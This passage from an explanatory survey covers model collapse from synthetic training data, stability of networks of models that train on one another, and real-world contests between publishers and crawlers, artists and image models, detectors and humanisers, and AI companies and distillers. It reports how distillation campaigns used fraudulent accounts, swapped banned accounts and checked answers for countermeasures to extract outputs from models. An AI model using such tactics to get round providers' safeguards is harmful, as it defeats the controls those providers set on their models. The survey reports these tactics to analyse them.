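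In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested generated text on a larger scale by training more than 1,000 language models, with up to three billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. An existing model generated the synthetic data by rewriting web pages, either more clearly or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web.

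Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone. Textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. Mixing one third textbooks with web text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but mixing in two thirds did worse. Rewriting probably works better because it keeps much of a page's content, whereas a textbook written from keywords depends mostly on what the generating model has already learned.

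Generated text can replace web text entirely if it is based on reliable sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million weights trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the lead, even though the two comparison models got extra practice at answering questions. Models trained on SYNTH did worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which a limited set of articles can't supply.

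The SYNTH team also had to plan for variety, because one large model kept producing similar questions even when they changed its instructions. They trained a separate model to write questions and varied the questions by type, difficulty, style and intended user.

Both projects cover only one generation of training on synthetic text, so they can't show whether the benefits would last if each new model wrote the next one's data. The usual safeguard, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep human data in the mix. Developers must then know which text people wrote, but *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about where text comes from, and warn that developers may otherwise have to rely on web data from before language models became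 common or on direct access to human writing.

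## Does a network of models that train on one another settle or collapse?

A network of models that train on one another can settle if each model keeps training on enough real data, but it may settle into a poor or uniform state. An analysis of drift in one shared corpus treats all the writers as a single source, whereas the outcome in a network also depends on whose output each model trains on and what real data each model has. So far the evidence comes from mathematical models and small experiments.

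### Learning from text that other models wrote

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) trained three copies of OPT-350m, a language model with 350 million weights. One copy had a private dataset of physics, chemistry and biology questions, another had school mathematics problems, and the third had school science questions. In each of 15 generations, every model answered prompts, and the answers went into a common pool. The models then trained on mixtures of the pool, their private data and a public collection of books.

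Each model was worse at the others' tasks than the specialists were when the models used no text from the pool, but this gap closed when half of the training data came from the pool. One model's loss, or prediction error, on another model's task fell from about 3 to about 2, the same as the specialist's. A model can therefore benefit from private data it never sees, because other models' output reflects that data.

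Vu and colleagues also see a cost in the models becoming more alike, but the experiment shows only that the models' scores became similar. Two models can make the same number of mistakes and still write different answers. The prompts also came from the private datasets, so the pool was probably much more relevant to the tasks than ordinary web text would be.

They explain both effects with linear regression. In a simplified version, two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 1. Model B has exact real data about it, while model A has none and starts at 0. Both publish their estimates every round. A's next estimate is the average of the two published ones, and B's is halfway between that average and its real data.

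| Round | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A improves from the start, while B gets worse before it recovers because it trains on A's mistakes. B's real data eventually bring both models close to 1. If B stopped using its real data after the start, both models would be at 0.5 after one round, with nothing to correct them. In the full theory, random errors would also build up with every round.

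In a simulation of four models that each had real data about only part of the problem, exchanging small or moderate amounts of generated data made the models more accurate than exchanging none. The gain was larger when their private data played a bigger role. The theory assumes that all new data are machine-made and that every model contributes equally, but new web data also include human writing, and some models produce far more text than others.

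### When a network is stable

Models may also draw on some sources more than others. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a network with a model at each node. A table W records the share of each model's generated training data that comes from each source. If a model takes 70 percent of that data from one source and 30 percent from another, its row contains 0.7 and 0.3.

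Each model also has a number β that limits how strongly it can amplify a disturbance in the data it receives:

β = λM/(α + λ(α − Lε))

Here λ is the weight of generated data relative to real data, so λ = 1 means half of each. M measures how strongly changes in the source models can affect this model's training, and α measures how strongly its real data keep it from shifting. The term Lε accounts for the gap between the sources' output and the model's real data. With λ = 1, α = 1 and no gap, β is M/2, so a model with M = 3 has β = 1.5 and one with M = 1 has β = 0.5.

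By the main theorem, a fixed point of the whole network is locally stable, meaning that small enough disturbances die out, if the spectral radius of the table diag(β)W is below 1. This table is W with each model's row multiplied by that model's β. Its spectral radius is the factor by which repeated multiplication by the table makes a disturbance grow or shrink per round in the long run.

Suppose two models train only on each other's output and their own real data, with β values of 1.5 and 0.5. A disturbance of size 1 in the second model causes one of at most 1.5 in the first, which a round later causes one of at most 0.75 in the second. Two rounds therefore multiply the disturbance by at most 0.75, and the spectral radius is √0.75, about 0.87. The pair is stable even though the first model can amplify errors, because the second at least halves them.

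If the second β is 0.8, two rounds give 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the spectral radius is about 1.10. The theorem then no longer guarantees stability, but the network may still be stable, because β is a worst-case limit and the real disturbances may be smaller or partly cancel out.

A longer loop is not necessarily more dangerous. Three models in a ring, each with a β of 0.9, have a spectral radius of 0.9, the same as two such models. A single loop with a factor of 1 or more removes the guarantee. Wei and colleagues describe the strongest loop as the main influence on the spectral radius, but many weak loops together can also raise it. In one of their examples, no loop has a factor above 0.225, yet the spectral radius is 0.9.

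That example comes from a set of four-node networks simple enough to solve exactly. Three nodes have a sensitivity of 1 and the fourth has a sensitivity of 1.8. The table shows how the networks behave when half the data are generated, and how far that share could rise.

| Network | Actual factor per round | Theorem's upper limit | Generated share up to which the theorem guarantees stability | Share up to which the network is stable |
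|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated nodes | 0.900 | 0.900 | 56 percent | 56 percent |
| Ring with weak links | 0.606 | 0.700 | 71 percent | 83 percent |
| Ring with strong links | 0.582 | 0.674 | 74 percent | 86 percent |
| All nodes linked | 0.600 | 0.900 | 56 percent | 83 percent |

Linking the nodes helped here because the sensitive node no longer trained only on its own output. Alone, it has a factor of 0.9, while each of the others has 0.5. When all four are linked, the whole network has a factor of 0.6, so the sensitive node recovers much faster and the other three a little more slowly. The theorem does not reflect this benefit in the fully linked network because it assumes every source is as sensitive as the worst one.

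The theorem covers only networks that start near a fixed point, and it does not show that one exists. It also assumes that W stays the same, although developers can change their data sources with each new model.

### Tests on clusters and photographs

Wei and colleagues tested the general pattern with four small generative models, using real data that formed eight clusters of points on a circle. One model, a GAN, was less stable than the others, and its position mattered more than the length of the loops. When the GAN belonged to a strong loop, all four models drifted further from the real data and their results varied more. The effect was weaker in a similar network where the GAN was less involved in such loops. Links between models can therefore spread one model's instability as well as dilute it.

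They then used four larger image models and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In every round, each model generated 10,000 images and trained on a mixture of 10,000 real and generated ones. In every network they tried, image quality fell as the generated share rose. Networks with the same overall strength of interaction behaved differently, as did two networks with the same links but different weights.

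These results fit the theory but don't test its threshold, because the experiments measured image quality, not β. The comparisons between networks are also uncertain. The fourth network is fully linked in the exact calculation, but in the discussion of the photographs it has sparser links than the rings. Shorter loops seemed to reduce the damage in the photograph tests but sometimes made it worse in the cluster tests.

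### A stable network can settle on a uniform state

A network can be stable while its models are nearly identical or all wrong.

In another example from Wei and colleagues, two models each produce a single number. The first has real data with a value of 1 and the second has real data with a value of −1. Each also trains on the other's output. They settle at

1/(1 + 2λ) and −1/(1 + 2λ)

and each round multiplies a disturbance by λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1.

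| Generated share | Where the models settle | Diversity that remains | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and −1 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 0.33 and −0.33 | 11 percent | 0.5 |
| 90 percent | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.3 percent | 0.9 |

Diversity here is the variance between the models' outputs. The pair is stable in every row, but with 90 percent generated data the two models are almost the same, and neither reproduces its own real data any longer. Whether this is bad depends on what the numbers represent. If the two values are noisy measurements of one quantity, their average is probably better than either, but if they represent two languages or artistic styles, the network has lost most of the difference between them.

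For larger networks with equal influence in both directions, the theory gives

final diversity ≤ real-data diversity/(1 + λμ)²

where μ measures how well connected the network is. It is zero if some models have no link to the rest, and small if only weak links join two groups. The formula assumes that all the models use the same λ and reproduce their training mixtures perfectly. In the two-model example μ is 2, so λ = 1 gives the factor of 1/9 in the table.

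Wei and colleagues also gave the four image models different real photographs, so that one trained on all ten classes and another only on cats and deer. Diversity between the models generally fell as they used more generated data, and it fell faster in a ring with strong links than in one with weak links. But the isolated models stayed different from each other, partly because each deteriorated in its own way, so high diversity can also be a sign of failure.

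### Text and image models that train each other

Models that produce different kinds of data may also influence each other. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a text model that chooses from a list of texts, such as hashtags, and an image model that produces images for each one. The paper represents the images for each text as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The text model samples some texts, calculates the probability that each text produced each resulting image, and averages these probabilities over the images to get its new probabilities of choosing each text. The image model re-estimates the centre and spread of each cloud from its own images.

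If the image model stays fixed, the text model almost always ends up with a single text. When the clouds are far apart, each image can be traced to the text that produced it, so the new probabilities are the frequencies in the sample. These probabilities then change at random, as word frequencies do in a corpus. When the clouds overlap, each image counts partly towards several texts, which makes the random changes smaller. With 1,000 samples per update, expected text diversity falls by at most 0.1 percent each time, so halving it takes at least about 690 updates.

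If the text model stays fixed instead, the clouds shrink, because each new estimate of their spread is slightly too low on average. The approximate factor per update is

1 − (d + 1)/(8(N + 1)p)

where d is the number of dimensions in an image, N the number of samples and p the probability of the text. With d = 2 and N = 1,000, the spread for a text with a probability of 34 percent halves in about 630 updates. For a text with a probability of 6 percent, it takes only about 110.

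When both models learn, each speeds up the other's loss of diversity. As the images for each text become less varied, it is easier to tell which text produced an image, and text diversity falls at closer to its maximum rate. As the text model concentrates on a few texts, the others become rarer and their images lose variety faster. In simulations, text diversity fell faster when the image model was updated more times between updates to the text model.

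Gao and Li then study two ways to stabilise the pair. The first is to add new texts to the list occasionally. If each update has a 5 percent chance of giving a new text 10 percent of the total probability, their formula guarantees a long-run average diversity of at least 0.18. Five equally common texts have a diversity of 0.8, while two texts with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent have a diversity of 0.18. The guarantee therefore rules out complete collapse but allows one text to dominate.

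The second method adds images from outside the loop. In the simulation, one outside image for every 1,000 generated ones was enough to keep the variety of images from vanishing. Adding more also kept the average image closer to the original. These outside images came from the same distribution as the original ones. Such images may be hard to find once people's own pictures start to imitate generated ones.

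Gao and Li chose all their parameters, including the five texts, two-dimensional images, sample sizes and rates of outside material, instead of measuring them on real systems. Their simulations contain no neural networks. The results show how this kind of feedback can work, but 690 updates in the simulation do not correspond to any number of months or model releases.

### Contamination as an epidemic

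*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) tries to connect such a loop to real rates using equations for infectious disease, with corpora and models as two populations. A corpus or model counts as infected if its share of generated data is high enough to reduce quality noticeably. Infected models contaminate corpora, and infected corpora contaminate the models that train on them. Filtering or retraining can clean an infected corpus or model.

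Contamination spreads from a small start if the basic reproduction number R₀ is above 1:

R₀ = √[c_D c_M/((r_D + t_D)(r_M + t_M))]

where c is the rate of contamination, r the rate of cleaning and t the rate at which old corpora or models go out of use. D stands for data and M for models. The square root appears because contamination has to pass through both populations to complete a cycle.

| Rate per month | Baseline | Basis |
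|---|---|---|
| Contamination of corpora, c_D | 0.216 | Partly fitted to six estimates of AI text on the web |
| Cleaning of corpora, r_D | 0.099 | Published detector accuracy and a rough estimate of detector use |
| Contamination of models, c_M | 0.340 | Assumed frequency of training and use of web data |
| Cleaning of models, r_M | 0.060 | Assumed |
| Turnover of corpora, t_D | 0.020 | Assumed |
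| Turnover of models, t_M | 0.030 | Assumed |

These values give √(0.07344/0.01071), or about 2.62. Wang's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give 1.10 and 6.63.

Only the rate for corpora is fitted to a trend, and the fit is weak. The six estimates rise from 5 percent of web text in January 2023 to 74 percent in April 2025, but the last is a projection from earlier figures. Less than half of the 0.216 comes from observed growth, and the rest comes from the assumed rates of cleaning and turnover. The estimates also measure how much text AI wrote or changed, not how much of it would harm a model. Wang calls the calibration illustrative and does not claim to have measured real-world R₀.

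Even with an R₀ of 2.62, most corpora and models are uninfected at any given time. At the baseline rates, the equations settle with about 11 percent of corpora and 19 percent of models infected. This assumes that a cleaned corpus or model can't be infected again, but Wang considers reinfection more realistic. If protection wears off at Wang's suggested rate of 5 percent a month, the equations settle at about 25 percent of corpora and 36 percent of models. So this network also settles, but it stays partly contaminated.

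Detection and removal of generated text had the most influence on R₀, though this ranking depends on the ranges Wang assumed. The equations also assume that all models and corpora mix fairly evenly. The equations no longer matched simulations of individual models and corpora well when a fifth of the models had ten times the usual traffic. This matters because a few companies' models may produce much of the generated text online.

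Wang also trained chains of GPT-2 language models (124 million weights each) on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the previous generation's output, but did not fit the epidemic equations to the results. After seven generations, perplexity (lower is better) was 33.5 with only real text, 35.9 with half real and half generated text, and 126.9 with only generated text. A model that counts as contaminated may therefore be only slightly worse if it still trains on plenty of real text.

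Using five source models instead of one hardly helped. Without real text, it reduced a perplexity rise of nearly 88 points by about 2, a statistically borderline difference. With half real text, there was no detectable difference. Vu and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from other models' output, probably because their models had different private data. Wang's source models had the same kind of real text and differed mainly in their random seeds, so combining their outputs added little new information.

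Gao and Li's methods add outside material to the loop, while Wang's main remedy removes generated text. Both approaches depend on telling real data from generated data.

### When retraining changes who the users are

A model's output can also change its future data by attracting some people and driving others away. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies a system that makes predictions for several groups of users. Accuracy plays the role of biological fitness, so groups that receive more accurate predictions grow and the others shrink. The developer then retrains the system on the users who remain.

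If the developer trains the system only once, the group for which it is most accurate eventually makes up almost the whole population. Suppose two groups are equally large and the system is right 90 percent of the time for one and 80 percent for the other. Average accuracy starts at 85 percent and rises towards 90 as the second group leaves, so the developer sees steady improvement even though the system has not changed.

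With unlimited data and computing power, retraining tends to favour exclusion of the group that is losing out. Suppose that the two groups need the same answer in 80 percent of cases and opposite answers in the rest, and that the system can't tell which group a user belongs to. The most accurate system gives the larger group's answer whenever the two differ, so the larger group gets 100 percent accuracy and the smaller one gets 80. The larger group then grows, which increases the overall accuracy gained by favouring it. The groups can coexist with 90 percent accuracy each if they are exactly equal in size, but the slightest imbalance ends this.

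The same reasoning applies more generally. If p is the share of group A, the average accuracy of any fixed system is

p × (accuracy for A) + (1 − p) × (accuracy for B)

which is a straight line in p. The best possible system follows whichever line is highest at each value of p, so its accuracy forms a bowl shape with the highest points at the ends. The slope of the bowl is A's accuracy minus B's. Since the slope of a bowl never falls from left to right, A's lead over B can't shrink as A grows.

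Real systems have limited data and computing power, so they don't always find the best solution, and this can make coexistence stable. For that to happen, a group's accuracy advantage must shrink as the group grows. Suppose group A receives 85 percent accuracy and group B 90 percent when A makes up 60 percent of users, and these accuracies are reversed when A makes up 40 percent. Whichever group is larger then shrinks. Saig and Rosenfeld identify several possible causes of this pattern, including measures to prevent overfitting, training goals that only approximate accuracy, and labels with more errors in one direction than the other. With faulty labels, more data from a group could pull the system further towards that group's errors. Many imperfect systems may still drive groups away.

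At any equilibrium of this game, all the remaining groups receive equally accurate predictions. This meets a common definition of fairness, but it may also mean that the groups the system served badly have already left. A developer who measures accuracy only among current users can't tell whether that has happened.

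## Are such arms races visible outside the laboratory?

Mutual adaptation is easy to find outside the laboratory, but none of the cases below fully demonstrates an arms race. That would require evidence that each side changed in response to the other and that both became more capable by a measure outside the contest. Distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's stronger model, comes closest. In all these cases, people and companies adapt along with the models, so a new behaviour may reflect a new policy or contract rather than a new skill.

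### Publishers and crawlers

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers not to download their pages, but a crawler can ignore the request.

Many websites changed these files once AI companies announced their crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) uses archived copies to trace the changes from January 2023. The share of pages that blocked OpenAI's GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced it in summer 2023, and blocking of Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers grew after their launch. The share that blocked Google's search crawler stayed level through 2025, so websites were probably reacting to AI companies and not to crawlers in general.

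In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the text in C4, a collection of web pages that many developers have used for training, these changes covered. Within a year, robots.txt files came to restrict about 5 percent of all the text in C4, and about 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. These figures measure what websites forbid, and crawlers may collect some of that text anyway.

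Some companies now run separate crawlers for different purposes, and websites treat them differently. In 2025 only 6 to 6.5 percent of websites blocked the crawlers that Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic use for search or to fetch pages at a user's request. A publisher that blocks these may lose readers who would have followed a link from an AI answer. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a robots.txt line, introduced by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, that states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. It also cites research in which blocking surged at first and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

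How often crawlers disobey robots.txt is less clear. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises studies which found that major AI crawlers generally respect it, but that compliance among AI bots as a whole is only moderate. Some apparent violations come from programs that falsely give a known crawler's name, so a website's records can wrongly implicate the company that runs that crawler.

In March 2025 Cloudflare began to offer decoy pages in direct response to crawlers that ignore a site's rules. These crawlers can end up in a maze of machine-written pages, which wastes their time and helps Cloudflare recognise them. This doesn't show that crawlers then got better at avoiding decoys.

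Publishers and collectors have therefore reacted to each other, but a longer list of forbidden crawlers doesn't make a website any better at stopping them. Some publishers and collectors have also reached agreements, and certain news outlets block every popular AI crawler except the one whose owner pays them for a licence.

### Artists and image models

Artists have a defence that alters the data models train on. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture that are meant to cause any model trained on it to learn the artist's style incorrectly. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the model's representation of what the picture shows.

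Other researchers soon found ways around these tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple, widely available image processing removed much of the protection that Glaze and two similar tools provided. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which recognised almost all images treated with Nightshade and could weaken the treatment.

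Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to move first. A better version of Glaze can protect the next picture, but copies already downloaded keep the old protection, and a collector can wait for a method of removing it. Published pictures, like old champions in an archive, don't adapt to newer opponents.

Both attack and defence have improved in published research. But academics defeated the tools to test them, and their results don't show that companies training image models have adopted such methods or needed to.

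### Generated music and text against detectors

The music streaming service Deezer reported that in October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, which typically means that software plays the tracks to collect royalties.

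Deezer has changed its rules several times in response. It began detecting AI-generated tracks at the start of 2025 and keeps them out of its recommendations. In June 2025 it started labeling them, and by the end of 2026 it plans to let users remove them from search results. It also excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments. Uploads kept rising throughout, perhaps because a generated track costs so little to make that uploading many is profitable even if most earn nothing.

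These figures show that the platform adapted to the uploaders, but give little evidence of whether the uploaders adapted to the platform. Developers of music generators have good reason to make songs sound better whether or not anyone tries to detect them. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent couldn't tell two AI-generated songs from a human one. The figures also don't show how good the detector is. Wendel reports progress in recognising music from generators that the detector has not trained on, but any track the detector misses is counted as human music, so a failing detector would make AI-generated music seem less common.

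Independent tests are a better guide to how well text detectors work. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) assembled more than six million generated texts for *RAID*, and found that detectors often failed on text from models they had not been trained on, or on text generated with different settings. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on text from then-recent models. All three did better than an older open-source detector, and the best made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. It also remained accurate on text rewritten by a "humaniser", a tool designed to make generated text harder to detect.

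Detectors have therefore kept up with at least some newer models. Humanisers exist only because of detectors, so here too there is evidence that each side responds to the other. To show that both have become more capable, researchers would need something like the master tournaments used for evolved robots, testing detectors from each year on text from all the other years. Both sides have improved if old detectors fail on new text while new detectors succeed on both. If new detectors fail on old text, they have only adapted to the latest machine writing.

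### Distillation between rival companies

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible outputs. Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal those probabilities, so the term now usually means training on the model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

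In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude. It made further accusations later that year, which Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

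| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million |

The later totals are larger, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding such traffic.

Each side appears to have changed its behaviour in response to the other. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned an account, the services that resold access replaced it with another. Anthropic built programs to recognise suspicious patterns across accounts, tightened its checks on new accounts, and began work on making Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse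 for ordinary customers.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, in which they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say these companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, which is the kind of countermeasure those checks are meant to detect.

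By November the defences seemed to be having an effect. In a Reuters report carried by both Constantin and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work. Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and another source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards. The sources are anonymous, and new American limits on renting computing power abroad, in force since November 19, could delay both companies further.

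This is good evidence of reciprocal change, and if the sources are right, the defenders also became more capable. The evidence that the distillers did is more mixed. Automatic switching and quality checks are more sophisticated than asking many questions, but Moonshot's move to Google and Meta avoided the strongest defences without overcoming them. The simulated prey of 1998 did something similar when they switched between staying still and moving fast. The models on both sides have improved, but their developers also compete for customers and would have improved them anyway.

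### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

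Chinese officials dispute the accusation. When American officials raised the issue in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

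Much of the technical disagreement is about which stage of training matters most. A developer can first train a model to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues that distilled answers matter mainly in the imitation stage. He says they are most useful when a model enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as difficult physics problems. After that, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer whose own company distils models, also attributes the major gains in ability to reinforcement learning.

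But a small contribution early on can be important. Reinforcement learning teaches a model little if all its attempts fail, which is also why predators made no progress when they evolved from scratch against expert prey. If distilled answers raise the success rate on a new kind of task from zero to 10 percent, the model can do most of the later learning itself, but it would not have got started without them. Developers could instead pay human experts to write such examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that Chinese companies use models mainly because they are much cheaper than experts, so losing access might raise costs more than it lowered the quality of the final model.

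Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet has one of China's most powerful models. This suggests that heavy distillation of Claude isn't necessary to build a strong model. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the agencies list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among DeepSeek's sources.

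The advisory has weaknesses too. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which makes some use of them plausible but doesn't show how much K3 gained.

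A fair test of how much distillation contributes would train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one on distilled answers and the other on examples from other sources, and compare them after reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj proposes that a US government centre study this question before Congress adopts stronger restrictions.

### Is the distiller a parasite?

Distillation does not harm a model the way a parasite harms its host, because the model is unchanged after answering 29 million questions. Distillers also pay for at least some of their access, since the agencies describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions.

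Copying harms the source company through competition. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a company that copies innovations avoids much of the research cost, and that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. If a new ability costs $100 million to develop and a rival can reproduce it for $10 million, the rival can charge less and still make money, so the developer may never recover what it spent, even though it keeps the ability.

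Distilled models resemble the parasites in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, more than they resemble tapeworms. Tierra's parasites left their hosts intact and harmed them by competing for memory, much as AI companies compete for customers. But those parasites could not reproduce without a host, while a distilled model keeps working if its source disappears, and its developer may need the source only for the next advance. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

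The same company can also play both roles, although the comparison suggests that the roles are fixed. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and that his own company, xAI, had done so with OpenAI's. Sokhansanj adds that the leading companies built their models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. By the same standard, a publisher whose readers now get their answers from a chatbot could call the chatbot a parasite.

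### Do AI tools reduce the writing they learn from?

AI tools might also reduce the supply of new human writing. When a programmer asks a question on a public forum, anyone can read the answer and any AI company can train a model on it. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the conversation stays private, and at most the company that runs the chatbot can learn from it.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) looked for this effect on Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared activity there with activity on similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about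 25 percent relative to these sites.

The drop in posts could have other explanations, since Stack Overflow was already in decline and a site that has answered most common questions needs fewer new ones. The comparison accounts for trends that all the forums shared, but not for events specific to Stack Overflow, such as its ban on ChatGPT-written answers in December 2022. The loss would matter less if only trivial questions had disappeared, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in post quality, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts.

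The effect may not extend to other kinds of sites. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but not in Reddit communities for programmers. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit. Some discussion may also have moved elsewhere, so a decline on one site doesn't measure the total supply of human writing.

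Even a large decline in forum activity would not be an arms race, because forum users aren't trying to beat the models. The models would be more like a population that depletes the resource it lives on, except that old answers remain available and models can learn some programming by running code. Any shortage of answers would probably appear first for new software, which the archives don't cover.
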